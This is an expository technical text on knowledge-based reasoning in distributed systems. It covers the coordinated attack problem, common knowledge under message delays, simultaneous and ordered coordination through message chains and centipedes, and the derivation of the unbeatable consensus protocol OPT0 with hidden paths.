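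1. Suppose both generals attack at time t in some run. "Both generals are attacking" is a necessary condition for either attack, so it must be common knowledge at that point.
2. Consider the last message delivered before t, and suppose that B received it. A can't tell whether it arrived. So there is another run in which it did not arrive and A has the same local state at time t. The two points are linked.
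3. Fewer messages arrive before t in this second run. Repeating step 2 removes the last delivered message each time, and after finitely many links it leads to a run in which no message arrives before t.
4. The generals do not attack at time t in that run. A chain of links therefore leads from the attack to a point where "both generals are attacking" is false, so this fact was not common knowledge after all.

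Therefore, if a protocol never lets one general attack alone, neither general ever attacks under it. Extra messengers and acknowledgements don't help, because the argument works for any finite number of deliveries.

The argument shows that unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge, but common knowledge can have other sources. If both generals can read the same clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Generals who had agreed the day before to attack at dawn, whatever happened, could do so without sending any messages. The argument rules out this case by assuming that the generals start without a plan.

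Relaxing the timing doesn't help the generals either. Halpern and Moses show that no protocol can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack. A protocol can meet a different specification, which requires only that a joint attack be very likely.

### When every message arrives

Halpern and Moses prove the same result for systems in which no message is lost but delivery may take arbitrarily long. Even a small, bounded uncertainty about delivery times can be enough to prevent common knowledge. In their example, a message from R2 reaches D2 either immediately or after exactly ε seconds, and the message doesn't include the time it was sent.

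D2 knows about the message as soon as it arrives. R2 can't be sure that D2 has it until ε seconds after sending it. As far as D2 can tell, the message may have arrived immediately, so D2 has to wait ε seconds after receiving it to be sure that R2 knows it has arrived. But the message may have taken ε seconds, so R2 can't be sure that D2 has waited long enough until 2ε seconds after sending it. Each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds, so the message never becomes common knowledge.

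If the delay were always exactly ε, the message would become common knowledge ε seconds after R2 sent it. The same would happen if R2 and D2 shared a clock and R2 wrote the sending time on the message. But real systems always have some uncertainty about when each machine starts and how long messages take. Halpern and Moses prove that in such systems, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it was common knowledge at the start. Strictly speaking, this applies to people too, since the muddy children may not all take in their father's words at the same instant.

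Databases and people still coordinate all the time. Halpern and Moses explain that most tasks do not require agents to act at exactly the same moment. Acting within ε seconds of one another, for example, requires only a weaker state of knowledge, which agents can often attain. In other cases, a designer can safely use a simplified model in which machines work in synchronised rounds and common knowledge can arise.

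In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) propose changing the definition instead, so that each agent's knowledge is attached to an event in that agent's own history rather than to a shared moment. Suppose a carrier pigeon always delivers its note, and takes between seven and eight hours. When the sender releases the pigeon, she knows that the recipient, on receiving the note, will know that she knew its content at the time of release, and so on without end. Under the new definition, they have common knowledge of the note's content, although they never learn anything at the same time.

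They apply this to an easier version of the generals' problem. Two generals want to attack at sundown, which both can recognise, and each needs at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary, who always arrives but takes between one and two hours. Under the old definition, the good conditions do not become common knowledge before sundown, and by then it is too late to prepare. Under the new one, they are common knowledge between the first general when she sends the emissary and the second general when the emissary arrives, so each can start preparing at that point.

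This is consistent with Theorem 4.3, because the generals don't have to start preparing at the same moment. The new definition doesn't help the original generals either, because it requires that both events happen or neither does. If the messenger is captured, a general's message is sent but never arrives.

### Agreeing simultaneously when some agents fail

Theorem 4.3 assumes that every agent in the group does its part, but designers often want agents to act simultaneously even when some may fail. In simultaneous Byzantine agreement, each agent starts with a preferred value, and the agents that work properly must all decide at the same time on the same value, which must be one that some agent started with. Possible uses include releasing stock market information fairly and coordinating the moving parts of an aircraft. Despite the word "Byzantine", much of this research concerns milder faults,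 such as crashes, in which an agent stops acting, and omissions, in which an agent fails to send or receive some of its messages.

Cynthia Dwork and Moses solved the problem for crashes in 1990. To find the earliest possible decision, they considered full information exchange, in which each agent sends its entire local state to all the others in every round. This can be impractical because the states grow exponentially unless the designer finds a way to compress them, and for some kinds of failure, finding the earliest decision is NP-hard. In *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (2025), Ron van der Meyden asks what agents can achieve when they exchange less information.

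Van der Meyden first clears up an ambiguity about which agents have to decide together. Some authors require this only of the nonfaulty agents, meaning those that never fail during the run. Others also require it of agents that have not yet failed but will fail later. He proves that the two requirements are equivalent for crashes and omissions, provided that every run has at least one nonfaulty agent.

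The proof again uses indistinguishable points. Suppose two agents have not failed by time m, and one of them decides at that time. There is another run that is identical up to time m but in which both agents remain nonfaulty forever, so they must decide together there. Their local states at time m are the same in both runs, so they also decide together in the original run, even if one of them crashes a moment later.

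An agent may not know whether it is faulty, so the decision rule uses belief, which is weaker than knowledge. An agent believes φ if it knows that, if it is nonfaulty, then φ is true. Common belief is defined like common knowledge, with "believes" in place of "knows". Each agent decides as soon as it believes that the nonfaulty agents have common belief that some agent started with a value v. If several values qualify, it picks the smallest.

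Van der Meyden proves two results about this rule when agents exchange limited information in synchronised rounds.

- If messages don't reveal which value an agent has decided on, the rule is optimal. No other protocol with the same information exchange always decides at least as early and sometimes earlier.
- If messages also don't reveal whether an agent has decided, and each agent keeps a reliable record of its own decision, the rule is an optimum. No other protocol with the same information exchange ever decides earlier, in any run.

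*Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange (Extended Abstract)* (Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues, 2025) works out when such a rule lets agents decide in particular protocols that tolerate crashes. In the textbook protocol FloodSet, each agent repeatedly sends the set of starting values it has heard of. If at most t of the n agents can crash, the agents gain the required common knowledge at time min(t + 1, n − 1). The usual version waits until time t + 1, which is one round longer than necessary when all but one of the agents may crash.

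If at most t of n agents can crash, no protocol lets them decide before time min(t + 1, n − 1) in a run without crashes, even with full information. Early crashes can speed up the decision. Dwork and Moses's protocol subtracts the "waste" from this time. The waste is the largest amount by which the number of crashes that the surviving agents have collectively detected exceeds the number of rounds so far. For example, with ten agents and at most five crashes, the agents normally decide at time 6. If they detect three crashes in the first round and the excess never gets larger, the waste is 2 and they decide at time 4. In SendWaste, a protocol designed by Alpturer and colleagues, agents send only the values they have heard of and a numerical estimate of the waste. They decide at most one round later than with Dwork and Moses's protocol, and their messages don't grow with the number of possible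 crashes.

The optimum result can fail if messages reveal that an agent has decided. Van der Meyden gives an example with four agents, up to three of which may fail to send some messages. Agents report any faults they have detected until they decide, then send only empty messages to show that they are still running. In the first round, agents 1, 2 and 3 fail to send their messages to agent 1. Agent 1 learns that it is faulty because its message to itself is missing. Any statement beginning "if I am nonfaulty" is then trivially true for agent 1, so the rule makes it decide at once and stop reporting faults. Agent 4, the only nonfaulty agent, detects no faults and cannot decide in round 3.

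Under a different protocol, agent 1 delays its decision and reports the three faulty agents in round 2. Agent 4 then learns that it is the only nonfaulty agent, so it has nobody to coordinate with and can decide in round 3. A rule with this advantage would require a faulty agent to consider how the timing of its decision affects the others. Van der Meyden leaves open whether any rule based on knowledge can do this.

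## Acting in a fixed order requires knowledge about what others know

Many tasks require agents to act in a particular order. Ben-Zvi's thesis *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011), which Moses supervised, describes a bank that has frozen Charlie's account. Charlie must make a large enough deposit, then Bob, at the bank's headquarters, must reactivate the account, and only then can Alice cash a cheque from Charlie. If she tries too early, she will be fined.

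By the basic theorem, Bob must know about the deposit when he reactivates the account, and when Alice cashes the cheque, she must know that Bob has reactivated it. So Alice must also know that Bob knows about the deposit. Knowledge about another agent's knowledge is called nested knowledge.

### The theorem for ordered actions

Let α_1, ..., α_k be a sequence of actions, one for each of the agents 1, ..., k. Moses calls the sequence ordered in R if, for every j from 2 to k, did_(j−1)(α_(j−1)) is a necessary condition for does_j(α_j), so each agent after the first acts only if the agent before it has acted. Two successive actions may happen at the same moment, because "has acted" includes acting now. The definition doesn't require anyone to act, so Bob may reactivate the account even if Alice never cashes the cheque.

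The theorem also needs a notion of memory. Agent i recalls a fact φ if K_i φ is stable, so that once i knows φ, it never stops knowing it. Moses's Theorem 5.3 then has four assumptions:

- The actions α_1, ..., α_k are ordered in R.
- Each agent j recalls did_j(α_j), the fact that it has performed its own action.
- Each α_j is a conscious action for agent j.
- ψ is a stable fact and a necessary condition for the first action, does_1(α_1).

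Then K_j K_(j−1) ... K_1 ψ is a necessary condition for does_j(α_j), for every j from 1 to k.

For two agents, let Bob be agent 1, Alice agent 2, and ψ the fact that Charlie has made the deposit.

1. When Bob reactivates the account, he knows that he is doing so, because the action is conscious. So he knows did_1(α_1).
2. Since Bob recalls this fact, he still knows it at every later point of the run.
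3. Take any point that Bob cannot distinguish from one of these later points. He has reactivated the account there too, so ψ was true when he did it. Since ψ is stable, it is still true. This applies to every point that Bob cannot distinguish from the later one, so he knows ψ. Therefore K_1 ψ is true whenever Bob has acted, not only while he is acting.
4. Alice cashes the cheque only if Bob has acted, so K_1 ψ is a necessary condition for her action.
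5. Her action is conscious, so by the basic theorem K_2 K_1 ψ is a necessary condition for it as well.

The same argument applies to a third agent. Once Alice has acted, she continues to know that she has. Her having acted implies that Bob has acted, and therefore that he knows ψ. So K_2 K_1 ψ remains true after Alice's action, which makes it a necessary condition for the third agent's action. By the basic theorem, the third agent must know this condition, so K_3 K_2 K_1 ψ must hold when that agent acts. Each further agent adds one "knows". The nesting goes no deeper because each agent needs knowledge only about those who act earlier. Bob does not need to know anything about Alice, whereas agents who must act simultaneously need common knowledge.

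The theorem can fail without stability or recall. Suppose ψ were "the money is in Charlie's account", which is not stable. Charlie could withdraw the money after Bob reactivates the account, and then nobody could know ψ when Alice acts. Or suppose Bob is a program that keeps no record of its actions, so it no longer knows about the deposit after reactivating the account. Alice may still be right to cash the cheque, but she can know only that Bob once knew about the deposit.

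Recall is a mild assumption. Moses points out that one extra bit in an agent's local state is enough to record whether it has acted. Ben-Zvi uses the same idea to show that forgetful agents need just as much communication as agents with recall. Adding a record that the protocol never uses changes what the agents know, but not what they do or which messages they send.

### When nested knowledge is enough

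Nested knowledge doesn't always make it safe to act. Suppose Bob learns of the deposit on Monday but waits until Wednesday to reactivate the account. If Alice learns on Monday that Bob knows, she has the nested knowledge that the theorem requires, but she would be fined if she cashed the cheque on Tuesday. She has to know that Bob has reactivated the account, and his knowing about the deposit doesn't guarantee that he has.

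The problem disappears if every agent acts as soon as its own condition becomes true. Let t_j be the first time at which K_j K_(j−1) ... K_1 ψ is true. Agent j can know only what is true, so K_(j−1) ... K_1 ψ is also true at t_j. Therefore t_(j−1) is no later than t_j, and the agents act in the right order. By the theorem, none of them could have acted earlier with the same exchange of messages. Nested knowledge is thus necessary and sufficient in such protocols, which Ben-Zvi calls non-hesitant.

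This gives a designer a way to order actions quickly, but only if the agents acquire the knowledge. Agents that share a clock and can fix all the times in advance need no messages, like the generals who had already agreed to attack at dawn. Ben-Zvi therefore studies actions that respond to a spontaneous event, which the agents cannot predict. If Charlie may make the deposit on any day or never, news of it has to reach Bob and Alice.

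### Message chains

Leslie Lamport analysed how information spreads in asynchronous systems, where messages can take arbitrarily long and agents have no common clock. He compared messages to light in the theory of relativity. No influence can travel faster than light, and similarly, an event at one agent cannot affect another agent until a chain of messages from the first reaches the second. Each step in the chain is either a message from one agent to another or a stretch of time at a single agent, such as the time between receiving one message and sending the next.

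Chandy and Misra, in *How Processes Learn* (1986), connected these chains to nested knowledge. Suppose a fact φ is false at one time, and K_m K_(m−1) ... K_1 φ is true at a later time. They proved that, in an asynchronous system, a message chain must have passed through agents 1, 2, ..., m in that order between the two times. It may also have passed through other agents.

The two-agent case shows why. Suppose no message chain has run from Bob to Alice since a time when φ was false. Consider another possible history in which Bob has done and received nothing since that time, while everything that could have affected Alice is the same. Alice cannot distinguish that history from the actual one. In that history, Bob has the same local state as when φ was false, so he does not know φ. Alice therefore does not know that Bob knows φ. For more agents, the proof follows a longer path of indistinguishable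 histories back to the time when φ was false.

Chandy and Misra also proved a converse about losing knowledge. If agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows φ, and φ later becomes false, then a message chain must have run from agent 1 to agent 2 in the meantime. In one of their examples, five agents in a row pass a single token back and forth, starting with the agent at the left end. When the middle agent holds the token, it knows that its left neighbour knows that the leftmost agent doesn't have it. The leftmost agent can get the token back only if the middle agent first passes it to that neighbour.

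Chandy and Misra's result and the theorem for ordered actions together imply that message chains are the only way to order responses to a spontaneous event in an asynchronous system. Alice has to wait for a message chain that starts with Charlie and passes through Bob. This argument relies on a variant of Theorem 5.3, because the original, like the basic theorem, excludes asynchronous systems. Ben-Zvi proves that message chains are still needed even when agents share a clock and can move at every step, as long as message delivery times have no upper limit.

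### How Alice can act without hearing from Bob

Now suppose that every message arrives within a known time limit, which is 10 days for messages from Charlie to Bob. Bob reactivates the account as soon as he hears about the deposit, and Alice knows that he follows this rule. Everyone shares a calendar, and senders date their messages.

Charlie makes the deposit on day t and immediately writes to Bob and Alice. His message reaches Bob on day t + 2 and Alice on day t + 4. The account is active from day t + 2, so Alice would succeed if she cashed the cheque on day t + 4. But she doesn't know this, because she cannot distinguish the actual point from one at which Charlie's message is still on its way to Bob. Such points exist until day t + 10, when the message must have arrived. Alice can then cash the cheque safely without having heard from Bob.

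Alice can cash the cheque sooner with the help of Susan, Bob's supervisor, whose messages reach him within 4 days. Charlie also writes to Susan, who hears about the deposit on day t + 3 and immediately tells Bob and Alice. Her message must reach Bob by day t + 3 + 4 = t + 7, so the account is certain to be active by then. In Ben-Zvi's version of the story, Susan's message reaches Alice on day t + 8. Alice then knows that Bob has already heard, so she can cash the cheque at once, two days earlier than before.

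Bob learned nothing new from Susan's message, because he had already reactivated the account on day t + 2. The message helped Alice because she could use its date and delivery limit to work out the latest day on which Bob could have heard. She still could not act on day t + 7, because she did not yet know that Susan had written to him. In general, suppose someone sends Bob the news on day s, with a delivery limit of d days, and Alice learns of this on day a. She can cash the cheque on day s + d or day a, whichever is later. These days are t + 10 and t + 4 without Susan's message, and t + 7 and t + 8 with it, so the message lets Alice cash the cheque on day t + 8 instead of day t + 10.

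An agent can also gain this knowledge from not receiving a message. In another version, Susan writes to Alice every day until she hears about the deposit, and her messages to Alice take at most 5 days. Susan hears on day t + 2, writes to Bob and stops writing to Alice. By day t + 7, Alice has not received the message that Susan would otherwise have sent on day t + 2. She concludes that Susan had heard by day t + 2 and that Bob must have heard by day t + 6, so she cashes the cheque on day t + 7 without having received any message about the deposit.

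Alice may even hear from Charlie before Bob does. Suppose Charlie writes only to her, and she gets the message on day t + 3. She can forward it to Bob, allow 5 days for delivery, and cash the cheque on day t + 8.

### Centipedes

In all these cases, someone learns of the deposit early enough to ensure that Bob hears in time, and Alice learns that this person has done so. In *Beyond Lamport's happened-before*, Ben-Zvi and Moses (2014) proved that some such pattern, which they call a centipede, is unavoidable. Its definition uses pairs (i,t) of an agent and a time, and two relations between pairs.

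- A syncausal chain from (i,t) to (j,t') is a message chain that may also include informative silences, such as Susan's. Whether it exists depends on what happens in the run.
- A bound guarantee from (i,t) to (j,t') means that t + D(i,j) ≤ t', where D(i,j) is the smallest total delivery limit along any route from i to j. It depends only on the network, so it is the same in every run.

Suppose a spontaneous event happens to agent i_0 at time t, and agents i_1, ..., i_k have to respond in that order. A centipede for these agents between times t and t' is a sequence of pairs θ_0, θ_1, ..., θ_k with three properties:

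- θ_0 = (i_0,t) and θ_k = (i_k,t').
- A syncausal chain runs from each θ_h to θ_(h+1).
- For each h from 1 to k − 1, there is a bound guarantee from θ_h to (i_h,t').

The centipede's body consists of syncausal chains, and its legs are bound guarantees. When Susan writes to Alice about the deposit, the body runs from (Charlie, t) through (Susan, t + 3) to (Alice, t + 8). The only leg runs from (Susan, t + 3) to (Bob, t + 8), because t + 3 + 4 is no later than t + 8.

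Ben-Zvi and Moses proved a theorem about systems with a shared clock and upper limits on delivery times. If a protocol in such a system always produces the responses in the right order, then every run in which the last agent responds contains a centipede ending at that response.

To see why the centipede must exist, suppose Alice acts at time t' in a run without one. Consider a second run in which everything that could have affected Alice by time t' is the same, but every other message takes as long as its limit allows. Alice has the same local state in both runs. If news of the deposit reached Bob by time t' in the second run, one could trace its route back to the last pair that could have affected Alice. Every message on the route after that pair took its maximum time, and the news still arrived by t', so there is a bound guarantee from that pair to Bob at t'. The pair would then complete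 a centipede, which would also exist in the original run. But the original run has no centipede, so Bob has not heard about the deposit by t' in the second run. Alice therefore does not know that he has, and a protocol that lets her act will sometimes make her act too early.

With more agents, the order of the pairs along the body matters. Suppose Dana may ship some goods only after Alice has cashed the cheque. Dana needs to know that Alice knows that Bob knows about the deposit. So whoever ensures that Alice hears must already know that someone has ensured that Bob will hear. One person can do both. If Charlie writes to everyone on day t, and his messages take at most 10 days to reach Bob and 12 to reach Alice, then Dana can ship on day t + 12, provided that she has heard from Charlie by then. The centipede has two legs, both starting from (Charlie, t).

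Every message chain through the agents in order is also a centipede, with each leg starting and ending at the same agent, so a centipede is a weaker requirement. How much weaker depends on the delivery limits. If there are no limits, no message is guaranteed to reach another agent by a given time, so the only centipedes are these message chains. If every message takes exactly its maximum time, early deliveries never happen, and the original event already determines when everyone can hear about it, so the centipede's legs can all start from that event.

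A centipede is necessary under any protocol, but it creates the required knowledge only if the messages contain the right information. If Susan's message to Alice were about something else, it would not give Alice the knowledge she needs. Ben-Zvi shows that centipedes are also sufficient when all agents remember everything and send their full history to their neighbours at every step. If those agents also act as soon as they have the required nested knowledge, they respond in the right order.

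### Minimum and maximum delays between actions

Some specifications also restrict how far apart in time the actions may be. If Alice may act only if Bob acted at least 5 days earlier, and ψ is a necessary condition for Bob's action, then Alice must know that Bob knew ψ at least 5 days ago.

A maximum delay between two actions can reverse which agent needs to know about the other. In *Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination*, Ben-Zvi and Moses (2012) consider a task in which Charlie's deposit leads a buyer to sign a contract and a seller to deliver goods no more than 5 days after the signing. The seller might miss the deadline by waiting for news of the signing, because the news may take a week to arrive. The buyer can always delay signing, so the buyer must know, when signing, that the seller will have heard about the deposit within 5 days.

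For example, suppose news of the deposit takes at most 10 days to reach the seller, who delivers at once. A buyer who hears about the deposit on day t + 4 can sign on day t + 5, since the goods will arrive by day t + 10. The seller may even deliver before the buyer signs, because the restriction only sets a latest delivery date. Because the buyer knows what the seller will know later, Ben-Zvi and Moses attach both an agent and a time to each "knows".

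In *Timely Common Knowledge* (2013), Gonczarowski and Moses allow limits on the time between any two agents' actions. These limits can make the conditions for acting circular, with Bob's action depending on when Alice will act and Alice's on when Bob will. Each agent must then know that the original event has happened and that every other agent's corresponding condition becomes true within the permitted time, so a finite chain of "knows" is not enough. Because the conditions refer to one another, one has to solve for all of them together, and the solution is called a fixed point. Ordered and simultaneous actions are both special cases. For simultaneous actions, all the limits are zero and the solution reduces to common knowledge.

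## Deriving a fast agreement protocol from the principle

In consensus, one of the most studied problems in distributed computing, agents that each start with a value must agree on one value, although some of them may crash. Castañeda, Gonczarowski and Moses (2014), in *Unbeatable Consensus*, used the knowledge of preconditions principle to work out when an agent may decide. Their protocol sometimes finishes many rounds before older ones, and no other protocol can speed up one of its decisions without delaying another.

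### The consensus task

Each of n agents starts with the value 0 or 1. The agents share a clock and work in synchronised rounds. Round m + 1 lasts from time m to time m + 1, and messages sent in a round arrive by the end of it. Every agent can send messages to every other agent. At most t agents crash in any run. An agent that crashes during a round may still send some of that round's messages, but it sends nothing afterwards. An agent is active until it crashes, and nonfaulty if it never crashes.

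A consensus protocol must meet three requirements in every run:

- **Decision:** every nonfaulty agent decides on a value.
- **Agreement:** all nonfaulty agents decide on the same value.
- **Validity:** if all agents start with the same value, the nonfaulty agents decide on that value.

With only two possible values, validity means that a nonfaulty agent can decide only on a value that some agent started with. Agents may decide at different times, so they don't need the common knowledge that simultaneous agreement requires.

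The derivation assumes full information exchange, so agents send their entire local states in every round. This settles what the messages contain, so the designer only has to find the right tests for when an agent may decide.

### Two decision rules

Say that an agent "knows of a 0" if it knows that some agent started with 0. The derivation then takes four steps.

1. By validity, an agent can decide 0 only if some agent started with 0. Validity restricts only nonfaulty agents, but an agent that is about to decide may turn out to be nonfaulty, so the condition is necessary for any agent's decision. By the basic theorem, an agent must know of a 0 when it decides 0.
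2. The designer now makes a choice: agents decide 0 as soon as they know of a 0. By step 1, no protocol lets them decide 0 any earlier.
3. By agreement, an agent can decide 1 only if no active agent has decided 0 or is deciding 0 now, since both agents may turn out to be nonfaulty. Because of the choice in step 2, an active agent has decided 0, or is doing so now, exactly when it knows of a 0. So an agent can decide 1 only if no active agent knows of a 0.
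4. By the basic theorem, an agent that decides 1 must know that no active agent knows of a 0.

Castañeda and colleagues turn these necessary conditions into a protocol called OPT0. An undecided agent i follows two rules:

- If i knows of a 0, it decides 0.
- Otherwise, if i knows that no active agent knows of a 0, it decides 1.

The rule for deciding 1 is safe because an agent can learn of a 0 only from another active agent. If no active agent knows of a 0 now, none ever will, so nobody will decide 0 later. To apply the rule, an agent must know that no other active agent knows of a 0.

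The theorem gives steps 1 and 4, but it doesn't determine which value a protocol should favour. A mirror-image protocol, OPT1, decides 1 as early as possible. The theorem also doesn't identify the local states in which an agent knows that nobody knows of a 0.

### How a 0 can spread unnoticed

Under full information exchange, an agent knows of a 0 exactly when it started with 0 or a message chain has reached it from an agent that did. Suppose that two agents, i and j, are both active at time m, and that j knows of a 0 but i does not. Then at least m agents have crashed:

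1. If j had known of the 0 before time m, it would have told i by time m. So j has only just found out, from some agent that knew of the 0 at time m − 1.
2. That agent must also have just found out at time m − 1, or it would have told j sooner. Tracing the news back in this way gives a chain of agents j_0, j_1, ..., j_m, where j_m is j and each agent first knew of the 0 one round after the agent before it.
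3. For each k below m, agent j_k knew of the 0 at time k but did not get the news to i in round k + 1. It must therefore have crashed in that round.
4. These m crashes happened in m different rounds, so they involve m different agents.

At time t + 1, such a difference would require t + 1 crashes, which is more than the maximum. So either all active agents know of a 0 by then or none of them does. This gives two simple protocols, which Moses's slides call P0 and Q0. In P0, every agent waits until time t + 1, then decides 0 if it knows of a 0 and 1 otherwise. In Q0, an agent decides 0 as soon as it knows of a 0, and decides 1 at time t + 1 if it still doesn't. (*Unbeatable Consensus* uses the name P0 for this second protocol.)

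OPT0 improves on Q0 by letting agents decide 1 before time t + 1. Consider what agent i can tell at time m about another agent j at an earlier or equal time k. There are three possibilities:

- **Seen:** a message chain from j at time k has reached i, so i has all the information that j had then.
- **Crashed:** i has evidence that j had crashed by time k, because i or an agent it has heard from received no message from j in round k or earlier.
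- **Hidden:** i has neither kind of information. Agent j may have been active at time k and may have known something that i doesn't.

A hidden path for i at time m is a sequence of agents j_0, ..., j_m such that j_k at time k is hidden from i for every k from 0 to m. If i doesn't know of a 0, then it has no hidden path exactly when it knows that no active agent knows of a 0.

Suppose first that there is no hidden path. Then at some time k nothing is hidden from i, so i has all the information that any active agent had at that time, and none of it includes a 0. An agent could learn of a 0 later only from an agent that was active and knew of it at time k, so no active agent knows of a 0 now.

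Suppose there is a hidden path. Then in another possible run, j_0 started with 0 and told only j_1 before crashing, j_1 told only j_2 before crashing, and so on, up to j_m, which is still active and knows of the 0. Agent i can't distinguish this run from the actual one, so it can't rule out that an active agent knows of a 0. The other run also respects the limit on crashes, because j_0 to j_(m−1) have already crashed in the actual run. Otherwise, their next messages would have reached i.

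An agent can therefore follow OPT0 without reasoning about anyone's knowledge. It decides 0 if it has seen a 0. Otherwise, it decides 1 if there is some time so far at which nothing is hidden from it.

### A run with two crashes

Suppose there are six agents, at most four of which can crash. Agent 1 starts with 0 and the others start with 1. In round 1, agent 1 crashes after its message reaches only agent 2. In round 2, agent 2 crashes before any of its messages reach another agent. No other agent crashes.

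At time 1, agent 3 has heard from everyone except agent 1, so it doesn't know agent 1's starting value. Agent 2 might have learned that value, and in fact it did.

At time 2, agent 3 has heard nothing more from agent 2, so it has no evidence about what agent 2 knew at time 1. Agent 2 might have told agent 4 about a 0 in round 2. Agent 3 therefore has a hidden path from agent 1 at time 0, through agent 2 at time 1, to agent 4 at time 2. Agent 3 still can't decide 1, even though none of the remaining agents knows of a 0.

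At time 3, agent 3 has received the time-2 states of agents 4, 5 and 6, and it knows that agents 1 and 2 had crashed by then. Nothing at time 2 is hidden from it, and none of these states contains a 0. It still doesn't know agent 1's starting value, but this no longer matters because no remaining agent knows of a 0, so none can learn of one later. Agents 4, 5 and 6 reason in the same way, so all four decide 1.

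| Agent | P0 | Q0 | OPT0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crashes undecided | decides 0 at time 0 | decides 0 at time 0 |
| 2 | crashes undecided | decides 0 at time 1 | decides 0 at time 1 |
| 3, 4, 5 and 6 | decide 1 at time 5 | decide 1 at time 5 | decide 1 at time 3 |

A hidden path at time m requires at least m crashes. So if f agents crash in a run of OPT0, every agent still active has decided by time f + 1, which is time 3 in this example.

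Under Q0 and OPT0, agents 1 and 2 decide 0 before they crash, while the survivors decide 1. The agreement requirement allows this because it covers only nonfaulty agents. But the disagreement would be unacceptable if, for example, the agents were database servers and a customer had already acted on agent 1's decision.

Uniform consensus requires all agents that decide to choose the same value, including those that crash later. An agent can then decide 0 only if some nonfaulty agent knows of a 0, and by the basic theorem the deciding agent must know that this condition holds. For example, an agent knows this if it knew of a 0 one round ago and is still active, because its messages have then reached everyone. Castañeda and colleagues derive a protocol from this stronger condition in which agents decide by time f + 2. The test for deciding 1 again depends on hidden paths.

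### What "unbeatable" means

A fair comparison of two protocols runs both with the same starting values and the same pattern of crashes. Protocol Q dominates protocol P if, in every such comparison, each agent that decides under P decides at least as early under Q. Q strictly dominates P if Q dominates P but P does not dominate Q, which means that some agent sometimes decides earlier under Q. A protocol is unbeatable if it solves the task and no other protocol that solves the task strictly dominates it. Van der Meyden calls simultaneous protocols "optimal" in the same sense, but compares only protocols with the same information exchange.

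An unbeatable protocol need not be the fastest in every run. With two or more agents, if all start with 1, they decide at time 0 under OPT1 but not under OPT0. If all start with 0, the reverse is true. No protocol can be as fast as both in every run, because every agent would have to decide at time 0, when it knows only its own starting value. Validity would require it to choose that value, so nonfaulty agents with different starting values would disagree.

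The proof that OPT0 is unbeatable uses the principle again. Suppose a protocol Q solves consensus and dominates OPT0. We can assume that Q also uses full information exchange.

1. OPT0 dominates Q0, because an agent that doesn't know of a 0 at time t + 1 knows that no active agent does. So Q also dominates Q0.
2. Agents that start with 0 decide at time 0 under Q0, so they must also do so under Q. They don't know that anyone started with 1, so they have to decide 0.
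3. Suppose that agent i first learns of a 0 at a later time m, from agent j. By the same reasoning applied to earlier times, j has already decided 0. As far as i knows, neither of them will ever crash, so i can't decide 1. Nor could i decide 0 before time m, because it didn't know of a 0. Since Q dominates Q0, i must decide by time m, so it decides 0 at exactly that time.
4. Under Q, agents therefore decide 0 exactly when they first know of a 0, as they do under OPT0. By steps 3 and 4 of the original derivation, an agent that decides 1 under Q must know that no active agent knows of a 0. Under OPT0, agents decide 1 as soon as they know this, so they never decide later than under Q.

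Q therefore cannot strictly dominate OPT0.

Halpern, Moses and Waarts had introduced this standard earlier and given a protocol that they believed met it. Under their protocol, an agent that has seen no 0 can decide 1 when it hears from the same agents in two successive rounds. Castañeda and colleagues found a faulty inductive step in the proof and a run in which OPT0 is much faster than their protocol.

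In that run, everyone starts with 1. Agent 1 crashes silently in round 1. Agents 2 and 3 both crash in round 2, but agent 2's last message reaches only agent n, while agent 3's reaches everyone except agent n. Nobody crashes in round 3, and then one more agent crashes silently in each round up to round t. Every survivor notices a newly missing agent in every round up to round t, so under the older rule it must wait until time t + 1. With t = 20 and at least 22 agents, that takes 21 rounds. Under OPT0, the survivors all decide after three rounds, because by time 3 they have pooled their information and nothing at time 1 is hidden from them.

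Agents can achieve this speed without repeatedly sending their full histories. They only need to report starting values and the earliest known round in which each crashed agent failed, and to send a short "I'm alive" message when they have nothing new. Castañeda and colleagues show that each agent then sends O(f log n) bits to each other agent over the whole run, where f is the number of agents that actually crash. Each agent computes for O(n) steps per round.

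OPT0 has the drawback that a single 0 can outweigh any number of 1s. Castañeda and colleagues also give a majority version, in which agents decide on a value once they know it has a majority. An agent that can't determine the majority waits until it has no hidden path, then chooses the more common of the values it has seen. This protocol is also unbeatable. *Unbeatable Set Consensus via Topological and Combinatorial Reasoning* (2016) extends hidden paths to set consensus, in which agents may settle on a limited number of different values instead of one.

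### Programs that test for knowledge

In its original form, OPT0 is a knowledge-based program, which means its tests are formulas about knowledge. A machine cannot run it directly, because what an agent knows depends on which runs are possible, and which runs are possible depends on what the program makes the agents do.

An implementation replaces each knowledge test with a concrete test of the agent's local state. The two tests must agree at every point of the system that the implementation itself generates. Because of this circularity, a knowledge-based program may have zero, one, or several implementations. For OPT0 with full information exchange, the concrete tests are whether the agent has seen a 0 and whether it has a hidden path.

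If agents exchange less information, similar rules lead to different tests. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden, 2025) describes a system in which each agent announces its decision. Until it decides, an agent that started with 1 sends a short message in each round. An agent can decide 1 at time m if it has just received more than n − m of these messages. If news of a 0 were still spreading, it would have passed through m agents that had already decided and stopped sending these messages, so the agent could have received at most n − m.

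Finding such tests by hand is difficult, so Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden automated the work with MCK, an epistemic model checker. MCK takes a description of a finite system and a formula about knowledge and time, and checks whether the formula is true in every run. It can also synthesise an implementation from a knowledge-based program with blanks in place of the concrete tests, by working out which local states belong in each blank. In these experiments, an agent's local state contained only the time and the agent's current observations, which guarantees exactly one implementation.

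Most of the experiments concerned simultaneous agreement, and they found decisions that agents could make earlier:

- In FloodSet, MCK found that the usual stopping time was too late with three agents and two possible crashes. This led to the earlier stopping time that Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues proved for groups of any size.
- If agents also count the messages they receive in each round, an agent that hears from nobody but itself can decide at once, because it is the only one left. Hearing from one other agent isn't enough to allow an early decision.
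- Remembering the previous count as well doesn't let agents decide any earlier, although it does help when they may decide at different times.

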